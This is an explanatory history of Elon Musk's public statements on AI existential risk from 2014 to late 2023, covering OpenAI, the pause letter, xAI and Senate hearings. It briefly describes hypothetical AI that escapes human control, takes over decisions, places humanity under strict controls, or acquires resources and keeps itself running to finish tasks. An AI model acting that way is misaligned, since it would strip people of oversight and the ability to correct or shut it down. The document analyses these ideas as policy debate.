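# Elon Musk's statements on the risk of human extinction from AI, from ChatGPT to December 2026

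## What Musk had said about AI before ChatGPT

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he bought the social network Twitter, now X, in October 2022. He also helped found OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Since 2014 he has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's existence. He kept warning of this after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, for reasons that changed over the years, while building xAI into a leading AI company.

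### From investor to co-chair of OpenAI

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google later bought, according to *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023). By 2014 he had also joined the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a start-up that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. Live Science's *Elon Musk* cites a CNBC interview in which he said he invested to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Also in 2014, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported that he had joined its advisory board.

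OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported commitments of $1 billion from Musk, Altman and other donors, but it received far less. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 and describes him as the main funder of the young organisation. OpenAI (2024) reports less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Both accounts can be true if most of the other donors' money came later.

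Musk explains why OpenAI was founded with a story in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a possibly sentient AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he repeated the story on the witness stand in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said at the time that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove a possible future conflict. It added that he would keep donating and advising. Six years later, while Musk was suing the company, OpenAI described a dispute over control. It said that in late 2017 he had asked for a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive, and that the other founders had refused. According to OpenAI,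 he then proposed merging it into Tesla, and when he left he told the other founders that their chance of success was zero and that he would build a competitor inside Tesla.

That is one litigant's version, and Musk contests parts of it. But Ortutay reports that he testified he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, and that new shareholders would have diluted his share over time. By his own account, then, he had wanted control of a company that was trying to build the advanced AI he feared.

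### The demon and the regulators

Musk's best-known early statement dates from 24 October 2014, when an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He replied that people should be very careful with it. "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," he said, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, "it's probably that." He then added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but cannot. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI endangered civilization as a whole, whereas car accidents, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed only some of its members. That September, as Pastis recounts,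 he tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He had called for regulation both at MIT and at the governors' meeting. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he told the governors that a company in a race cannot slow down alone because its competitors will crush it, so a regulator must make all of them pause until it is satisfied that the work is safe.

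Musk's demon image makes one definite claim, that the builders of a very capable AI will overrate their power to control it, but he gives no mechanism. Fox News remarked in 2014 that Musk was not specific about any particular threat and appeared to be theorizing out loud. His tweet about world war concerns a different danger, which doesn't require a machine to escape human control. His argument to the governors is the most developed of these early statements, and it rests on a testable premise, that competition stops a single company from slowing down. Its weakness is that a US regulator can make US companies pause, but by September Musk himself was describing a race between countries. At MIT he had spoken of oversight "maybe at the national and international level", without saying how the international part would work.

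Neither at MIT nor before the governors did he offer a probability or a date.

### What the terms mean

Musk's word "existential" has a history in philosophy. In 2002, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Human extinction is the plainest case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds two others: a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even to a large and prosperous population. On this definition, a disaster could kill billions without being existential if the survivors could rebuild and still influence their own future.

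How much a speaker has to prove depends on this distinction. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill everyone, because people live all over the planet and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably, and proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, avoided the phrase when he drafted a public statement in 2023. It "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people", he said in an article by Will Douglas Heaven that The Living Library reposted. Musk's wording to the governors, "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", could describe either a permanent collapse or extinction. When he does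 not specify, it is safer to assume the broad sense, which covers both.

P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that people mean different things by "doom" and that no scientific method produces the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the pioneers of modern AI, gives a figure but says that anyone who does so is making a wild guess. An estimate also needs a time limit. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a decade and about 63 percent over a century, so two people who agree on the yearly risk can still quote very different numbers. Musk has given his own estimates since 2024.

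Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches them. Live Science reported that in August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He often uses a still more demanding measure, AI "smarter than all humans combined". A system might outdo every individual expert well before it outdid all of humanity working together, so a prediction of when AI will reach one level doesn't apply to the other.

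A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that frontier models are general-purpose, meaning they can do a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. It is hard because developers train a modern model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something slightly different from what they had in mind. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading developers have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Alignment can fail without malice. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system might acquire resources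 or keep itself running because doing so helps it finish a task, though not every capable system will necessarily behave that way. In Musk's image of summoning a demon, the overconfident summoner therefore illustrates the problem better than the demon, which is wicked.

### ChatGPT and the larger audience

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and follow-up questions, as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described how it was trained. People first wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers. It then adjusted ChatGPT to earn higher scores. The company warned that ChatGPT still sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". *ChatGPT sets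 record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported a study by the bank UBS, which estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

News coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published from six months before the release to six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Language of danger appeared in 37.7 percent of the articles before the release and 44.8 percent afterwards, and the relative frequency of warnings tripled. Two annotators read 400 sentences that touched on danger, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in roughly a third of the earlier sentences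 and roughly two thirds of the later ones.

Much of this increase came from stories about fraud, cheating in exams and other ordinary misuse, so fear of extinction does not explain most of it. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count, and a remark like Musk's about the demon belongs in that group. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and they concede that Google, which they used to find the articles, may favour recent ones.

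Opinion surveys point the same way, though less precisely. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a nationally representative US survey, found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021, but ChatGPT was only one of the things that happened in between. Mannie (2023) noted that June that most people had never heard of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a year earlier, and that some of the field's founders were now saying AI could wipe out humanity. The audience kept growing. Fortune (2026) compared two posts by safety researchers. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic passed 100 million within days. After 2022, many of Musk's listeners had used the kind of machine they had to imagine when he talked about demons in 2014.

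### Reading the record

Musk's statements about AI come from interviews, posts on X, remarks to reporters and testimony in court. Most are spoken or very short, and he words the same idea differently from one month to the next. Reports of his statements vary the wording further, as the MIT remark shows.

Musk hedged that remark twice in one sentence, with "if I had to guess" and "probably". Live Science printed both hedges in its article but left them out of its headline, which calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that he had warned "in no uncertain terms". The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* put the words "biggest existential threat there is" in quotation marks, directly above the milder sentence from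 his talk. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* changed "demon" to "devil". These reports correctly convey that Musk was worried about AI but mislead readers about how sure he was, an error that becomes more serious once he starts giving percentages.

In April 2026, Musk told the court that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Axios reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk was under oath and faced questions from the other side, but he was also trying to win the case and was describing events more than ten years old. His account of the meeting may well be right. Still, the MIT transcript is better evidence of what he thought in those years, because it records what he said at the time, before the lawsuit.

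Since 2024, Musk has sometimes given the chance that AI will "go bad", which may not mean that everyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that surviving until a given date is different from never going extinct, so a probability is not very informative without a time horizon.

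## The pause letter, TruthGPT and the founding of xAI, December 2022 to July 2023

### Training AI to be "woke"

On 3 December 2022, three days after ChatGPT's release, Musk called it "scary good" and added, "We are not far from dangerously strong AI," as Fortune (2022) reported. The same month he suspended OpenAI's access to Twitter's database, which the company had used for training, saying he needed to know more about its governance and revenue plans. He had already tweeted in 2020 that his confidence in OpenAI's safety was "not high".

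On 16 December he gave a different reason for concern: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Prakash, 2023). The post was part of an exchange with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a March article in Fortune (2023), Altman had complained about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of his company's AI and then took offence. Another user asked Altman whether he could "turn off the woke settings for GPT", Fortune (2023) reported in November, when Musk presented his own chatbot, Grok.

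Musk uses "woke" for models trained, as he sees it, to put progressive norms above truth. His post claims that such training teaches a model to lie and that a lying model is deadly. He did not argue for either claim or say who would die or how, and he made the fuller case only from 2024 on. His use of "lie" is also too broad, because it covers refusals, which may be foolish but aren't false statements. In February 2023, for example, he replied "Concerning" to a user who had shown ChatGPT refusing to use a racial slur in a hypothetical scenario.

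By then he wanted a competitor to ChatGPT. On 17 February he posted "What we need is TruthGPT", according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. The same day, in a post quoted in Mollman's *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (2023), he complained that OpenAI, which he had intended as an open-source counterweight to Google, was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Ten days later the news site The Information reported that Musk had been talking to researchers about a new laboratory and had approached Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead it. Babuschkin described a more modest goal than Musk's posts had: to improve "the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models. He said Musk wanted a more reliable model rather than one with fewer restrictions.

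### The pause letter

Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023. State records list him as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, thirteen days later. Musk's signature lists him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but does not mention X.AI.

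The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which should ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted measures that would take far longer than six months, including new AI regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

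The pause letter argued mainly that laboratories were racing to build AI systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs or develop minds that might eventually replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. They said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", a description that fits several signatories, including Musk. They also cited OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

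The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, though the questions about replacement and loss of control come close to it. The letter also does not mention political bias. Its line on propaganda is closest to Musk's December post, but it concerns a flood of falsehoods reaching the public, not models that learn to lie for the sake of progressive norms.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) set out the limits of the request. A pause would not have stopped other AI research or the use of products already on the market, and it would have applied only to the few companies able to train such large models. According to the FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories found out about it only when the institute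 asked them to sign. So although Musk endorsed the letter by signing it, it is weak evidence of how he would have made the case himself.

Musk's name was among more than 1,100 on the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Someone had maliciously added false names in the first days, but the institute vouched for those at the top of the list, including Musk's. In his own remarks in March, he asked for something less drastic than a pause. Mollman reports that he told Tesla investors, "We need some kind of, like, regulatory authority," to make sure that AI development served the public interest.

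### The interview with Tucker Carlson

In mid-April the software developer Mckay Wrigley posted that people were failing to grasp how fast AI was improving and that it would hit them "like an asteroid". Musk replied on 16 April that he had seen this coming since well before GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, and had tried to warn the public for years. He added that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation. He told the same story in court three years later. Both accounts are his own, so the post doesn't independently confirm the story, but it shows that he was telling it before he sued OpenAI. Wrigley's asteroid image described people caught by surprise, not a collision that kills everyone. Musk didn't use the word in his reply, although the headline on Mollman's article presents him as agreeing with it.

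That week Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was also laying the groundwork for AI legislation. Musk wrote "Good news!" and predicted that regulation would be far more important than it seemed.

Fox News broadcast Musk's interview with its host Tucker Carlson in two parts, on 17 and 18 April. In the sentence that made the headlines, he called AI more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly built cars, a comparison much like the one he had made before the governors in 2017, because "it has the potential of civilization destruction". *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, by Duffy and Maruf, includes the qualification he put in the middle of the sentence: "however small one may regard that probability, but it is non-trivial". Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* has "civilizational" instead of "civilization", with no difference in meaning.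 The Associated Press reported him as saying that AI could destroy humanity, which is a stronger claim than this sentence makes, since a civilization can collapse and leave survivors.

In April 2023 Musk described two dangers, loss of control and deception, without saying which worried him more. Carlson asked whether AI could take over, reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and make decisions for people. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk replied, according to the transcript in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*. On deception, Good Morning America quotes him as saying that there was "certainly a path to AI dystopia", namely training AI to be deceptive, and he told Carlson that ChatGPT's makers were training it to be "politically correct". Musk had now added an outcome, dystopia, to his December claim, but he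 still did not explain how deceptive training would lead to it. The two dangers are separate, because a machine could escape human control without lying, and a company could keep full control of a machine that lies to its users.

Musk proposed a government agency to guard against loss of control. He wanted rules in place before a disaster, because afterwards "it may be too late" and "the AI may be in control at that point", according to National Review. The agency would first gain insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules. He had something like the Federal Aviation Administration in mind, according to CNBC's report, carried by Newsio. He hoped that the major companies would accept the agency's rules "grudgingly", according to PYMNTS. Speaking from experience, he said that the regulations for a production car could fill the room, and that a rocket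 launch probably needed approval from half a dozen or more federal agencies, RICentral reported. "It's not fun to be regulated," he said. From September he called such a regulator a referee. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) summarised the second part of the interview, in which he added that AI would probably have a "significant influence" on elections.

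Musk's proposed agency would be slow to act because it would begin by studying AI, whereas the pause letter demanded an immediate halt. The two proposals are compatible, because a pause could have given the agency some of the time it needed. Without a pause, the agency would have to write rules for a technology that kept advancing while officials learned about it.

Musk told Carlson that he would counter deception with an AI of his own: "I'm going to start something which I call TruthGPT." He described it as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He thought this "might be the best path to safety", since "an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans", who are an interesting part of it. The Associated Press described this as an AI that wants to understand humanity, but Musk had said the AI would try to understand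 the universe. He also spoke of the project as something still to come, although he had formed X.AI Corp. more than five weeks earlier.

### A small chance, "but it's not zero"

On 16 May 2023, David Faber of CNBC asked Musk what percentage chance he gave of AI destroying humanity. Musk did not give a figure. In CNBC's transcript (2023), he says that events after artificial general intelligence are very hard to predict, that there is "a strong probability" of a much better life and an age of abundance, and that there is "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". He added, "Hopefully that chance is small, but it's not zero."

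A week later, on 23 May, he told The Wall Street Journal's CEO Council, "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero." Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival*, reports that he also spoke of a "non-zero chance of it going Terminator", after the film in which machines turn on people. Both statements are plainly about extinction, unlike the April sentence about civilization. They are still very vague as estimates, because a small but non-zero chance could be one in a million or one in twenty, and he set no time limit.

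At the Journal's event, Musk was more worried about AI controlling humanity than about extinction. "I don't think that AI's going to try to destroy all of humanity," he said, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk raises concerns over advanced AI*, "but it might put us under strict controls." Business Insider reports that he imagined an AI taking charge for the safety of humans and becoming an "uber-nanny". This affects how to read his probability estimates, because the broad definition of existential risk includes permanent control of this kind. Someone who thinks annihilation unlikely and strict control more likely should give a higher probability of existential catastrophe than of extinction. Musk came close to making this distinction when he warned that advanced AI might either eliminate humanity's growth or constrain it.

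He again asked for a public body, this time an "insight committee", which would follow what the companies were doing and propose safety rules. He also argued for more competition, saying that Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Microsoft, were already in the race and that there should be "a significant third horse". He suggested that X.AI might work with Twitter and Tesla much as OpenAI worked with Microsoft. In the CNBC interview he had asked who would control an "almost godlike intelligence" if OpenAI built one. Microsoft had rights to the software and the trained models and could cut OpenAI off at any point, so he suspected that it had more power than OpenAI's leaders realised. A third competitor would address this worry about concentrated power, but it would not slow the race that the pause letter had described and would probably speed it up.

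On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the musician Grimes, Musk's former partner. Musk did not sign, and The Next Web (2023) called him "a notable absentee". Good Morning America's story on the statement also quoted Musk and mentioned his signature on the pause letter, so a hurried reader could easily have thought he had signed both. His absence is hard to interpret. He had said much the same thing aloud a week before, and the statement, unlike the letter, did not call for a pause. A serious quarrel with the organisation is an unlikely explanation, because six weeks later its director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising Musk's company.

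### Why he signed the letter

Musk told Faber on 16 May that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had wanted him to sign the pause letter. "I knew it would be futile," Musk said. He said he had signed to put his recommendation of a pause on record, and that he had "absolutely not" thought there would be one. Faber pointed out that Musk was starting an AI company at the same time and asked how it would differ from OpenAI or Google. Musk answered that there wasn't enough time to explain and promised a launch event.

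He repeated the explanation at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 June, where it attracted more notice. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted to say for the record that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He also warned of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless in creating AI far smarter than the smartest human. He still thought a good outcome was most likely, and he said that if an AI apocalypse came, he would want to be alive to see it.

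Many people shared Musk's doubts about the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, objected that the research would happen in China instead. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, thought the call "not plausibly implementable". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that each company might prefer a general halt and still lose by stopping alone. Musk had made the same point to the governors in 2017. The letter's drafters had also considered this problem, so they wanted the pause to include every key developer and governments to be ready to step in. They believed that the laboratories themselves would like a pause and that a joint public promise would relieve the pressure to keep going.

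Recommending a policy one expects to fail is not dishonest. But because Musk admitted that he expected failure, his signature is evidence that he preferred a pause, or at least wanted to be on record as preferring one, but not that he was planning for one.

### The launch of xAI

On 12 July 2023 Musk announced xAI, whose stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) connects it with the X.AI business that Musk and Birchall had incorporated in March. The founding team was Musk and eleven other men, including Babuschkin. Most of the eleven had worked at Google or DeepMind. Hendrycks was an adviser, and TIME describes him as a safety adviser. In 2021 he had predicted on an online forum that Musk would return to building "safe advanced AI" in 2023.

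Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, told Bloomberg that day that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a call for a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". Hoffman was hardly a neutral judge, as he had co-founded a rival start-up, Inflection AI, but the dates support his objection. A pause that began on 22 March would have lasted until late September at the earliest. Musk launched xAI in July, and the Financial Times had reported in April that he had already bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project.

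In Musk's defence, the letter did not forbid any of this. It covered the training of models stronger than GPT-4, and X.AI had no such model. But that also makes the timing look worse, because a pause would have stopped OpenAI and Google from training stronger models while a newcomer hired researchers and bought hardware. The size of that advantage is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute, answering a question about rival countries, said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If Musk really believed that no pause would happen, as he explained in May and June, he cannot have signed to gain time, but his signature is also less meaningful as support for a pause.

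On launch day, he explained why he was building AI after asking others to stop. He was speaking with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, on Twitter Spaces, the network's live audio service. He said that if he "could press pause on AI or really advanced AI, digital superintelligence", he would, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". NBC San Diego compares this to joining an opponent one cannot beat. He also told the congressmen that he would be surprised if superintelligence did not exist within roughly five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. Fortune China (2023) reports that two days later he said he also wanted to influence the future.

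The first explanation, that nobody will stop, shows why a pause fails but not why one more competitor would make people safer. For that, xAI's approach would have to be better than its rivals'. Musk argued that it was in a longer discussion with his new colleagues on Twitter Spaces on 14 July. He said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*) and that he meant to build "a good AGI". Kyle Kosic, one of his engineers and formerly of OpenAI, gave a simpler reason for another company. He thought the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of organisations would monopolise it.

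Musk's own argument was a more detailed version of the one he had given Carlson. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". It would want to understand the universe, and to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than human beings (Fortune, 2023), and he reasoned that a curious machine would therefore keep humanity. On launch day he had said he thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity". He called the argument "my sort of theory" and later gave fuller versions of it.

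OpenAI had announced a new team for superintelligence on 5 July, a week before the launch, and warned that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Musk's theory relied on the AI finding people interesting rather than on people supervising it.

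## The call for a referee, September 2023 to 2025

### The closed meeting in the Senate

Two months after launching xAI, Musk took his request for a regulator to the US Senate. On 13 September 2023 he spoke at the first AI Insight Forum, a private meeting that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, had called to prepare AI legislation. Schumer hosted it with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders*, 2023). He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject and promised nine such forums, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

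Miller counts 22 speakers and more than 65 senators, about two thirds of the Senate. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were there, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies algorithmic bias. The press and the public could not attend. Each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). The other senators could listen but not question the speakers.

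The meeting was closed, so most of what Musk said there is known second-hand. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) relies on one unnamed person who was in the room. According to that person, Musk called AI a double-edged sword that could do great good but also put civilization at risk. He told the senators to worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars, and described data centres big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend today. He also said he had raised the dangers of superintelligence with senior officials in China. Musk confirmed the "double-edged sword" remark to reporters, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk calls for AI 'referee' as tech moguls gather*. Other people at the meeting told the Associated Press that he and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had brought up existential risk.

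Edgerton writes that "deeper AI" apparently refers to deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. That seems unlikely, since self-driving cars use deep learning too. Musk probably meant AI far more capable than today's. The distinction suited Tesla, which sells self-driving technology, but Musk drew a similar one in Britain seven weeks later and gave a reason.

### What the referee would do

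Musk made his best-known remarks of the day outside the room, where he told reporters that it was "important for us to have a referee". He said that sports games are better with a referee because the referee makes sure that players obey the rules and play fairly, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*. According to Reuters, he added that a regulator would ensure that companies act safely and "in the interest of the general public".

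The comparison explains why a company might want a regulator. Fouling gives a player an advantage, and a referee removes it by punishing fouls on both sides. Musk had made much the same argument to the governors in 2017, when he said a company in a race cannot slow down alone. According to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023), Schumer reported similar reasoning from the forum, namely that other firms would not agree on safeguards even if the companies present did.

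But a sports referee applies rules that a league wrote before the match, and Musk had no rules to offer yet. The comparison also leaves out the public, since a foul hurts the other team but an AI accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Companies might therefore consider a set of rules fair to one another even if it left everyone else exposed. Musk addresses this problem in his remark about the general public.

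Musk said the process of making rules "starts with insight". A group would first study the situation and then propose rules, the industry would raise objections, and once there was "sort of a consensus", the result would become law or regulation. In April he had told Tucker Carlson that the agency would ask the industry's opinion before proposing anything. Having the industry respond after the proposal is closer to how US agencies work, since they usually publish a draft rule and invite comments. But his sequence leaves out the law that Congress must pass before an agency can issue binding rules. Because legislation comes only at the end, Musk's study group could start work early but could not force a company to show it anything.

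Musk called for a federal department of AI, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023), which cites CNBC. When he spoke to Fox Business and other reporters, he instead predicted a separate agency, like those that regulate aviation and communications, which he called "likely at some point". He did not know when, and thought Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate AI.

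Few people there would have disagreed with him about Congress. Rounds answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether senators were ready to write legislation. Schumer was more hopeful and spoke of passing something in "months", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*. He also said the European Union had moved too fast.

Studying AI before regulating it makes sense when nobody knows which rules would work, but it is hard to reconcile with Musk's own urgency. On the same day he said that "we have to be proactive rather than reactive", and in July he had predicted superintelligence within roughly five or six years. Studying the technology, drafting rules, hearing objections and passing a law through Congress could take much of that time.

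### "Above zero"

Before leaving, Musk told the reporters, "There is some chance above zero that AI will kill us all." He added that he thought the chance was low. As in May, he was talking about extinction and gave no number or time period.

SiliconANGLE also quotes Musk as saying that a low chance is worth acting on because people should consider "the fragility of human civilization" and the consequences of AI going wrong are severe. This argument depends on the probability multiplied by the harm. If the chance of AI killing all eight billion people were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be eight million lives, and few governments would ignore a danger of that size. But the argument requires at least a rough figure, because a low chance above zero could also be one in a billion. The expected loss would then be eight lives, which would hardly justify a federal department.

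At a later forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December, which Musk did not attend, Schumer gave each of the seventeen participants half a minute to state a p(doom). Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that an exact number was not very useful, because a coin flip and Russian roulette are both unacceptable odds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question, saying that people are deciding what will happen, not forecasting the weather. He also noticed that the participants who answered "zero" were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Musk also had a financial interest in AI, but he had answered "above zero" in September.

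### Objections to the forum

Schumer had asked everyone in the room whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and he reported that "every single person raised their hands". Musk remembered "almost everyone" doing so. The question was so broad that agreeing committed nobody to anything. Musk's referee was also easy to support partly because he had not yet said what it could forbid. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Miller reports that some speakers wanted a new agency, while others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. No company made any new commitments.

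Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He did not see why Congress should invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to give advice on making more money and then shut out the public. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were proposing a rival plan for an authority that could audit certain AI systems for harms before licensing them. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who did attend, complained that the senators sat there and asked nothing, and she wanted Congress to put forward a bill. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the wider public.

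Schumer replied that the field was highly technical and that Congress needed to hear from experts, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023). He likened the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The need for expertise is a good reason to invite the companies but not to meet them in private. Raji thought the organisers had taken care to balance the conversation. She had used her time to talk about harms that AI was already causing, and she said it remained to be seen whose advice the senators would take.

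Confino observes that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, two months after Meta released such a model. A similar advantage for Musk is harder to find, because a regulator that began by studying the industry would have placed very little burden on xAI or its competitors.

### Bletchley Park

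On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially "catastrophic" harm from AI, according to *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023).

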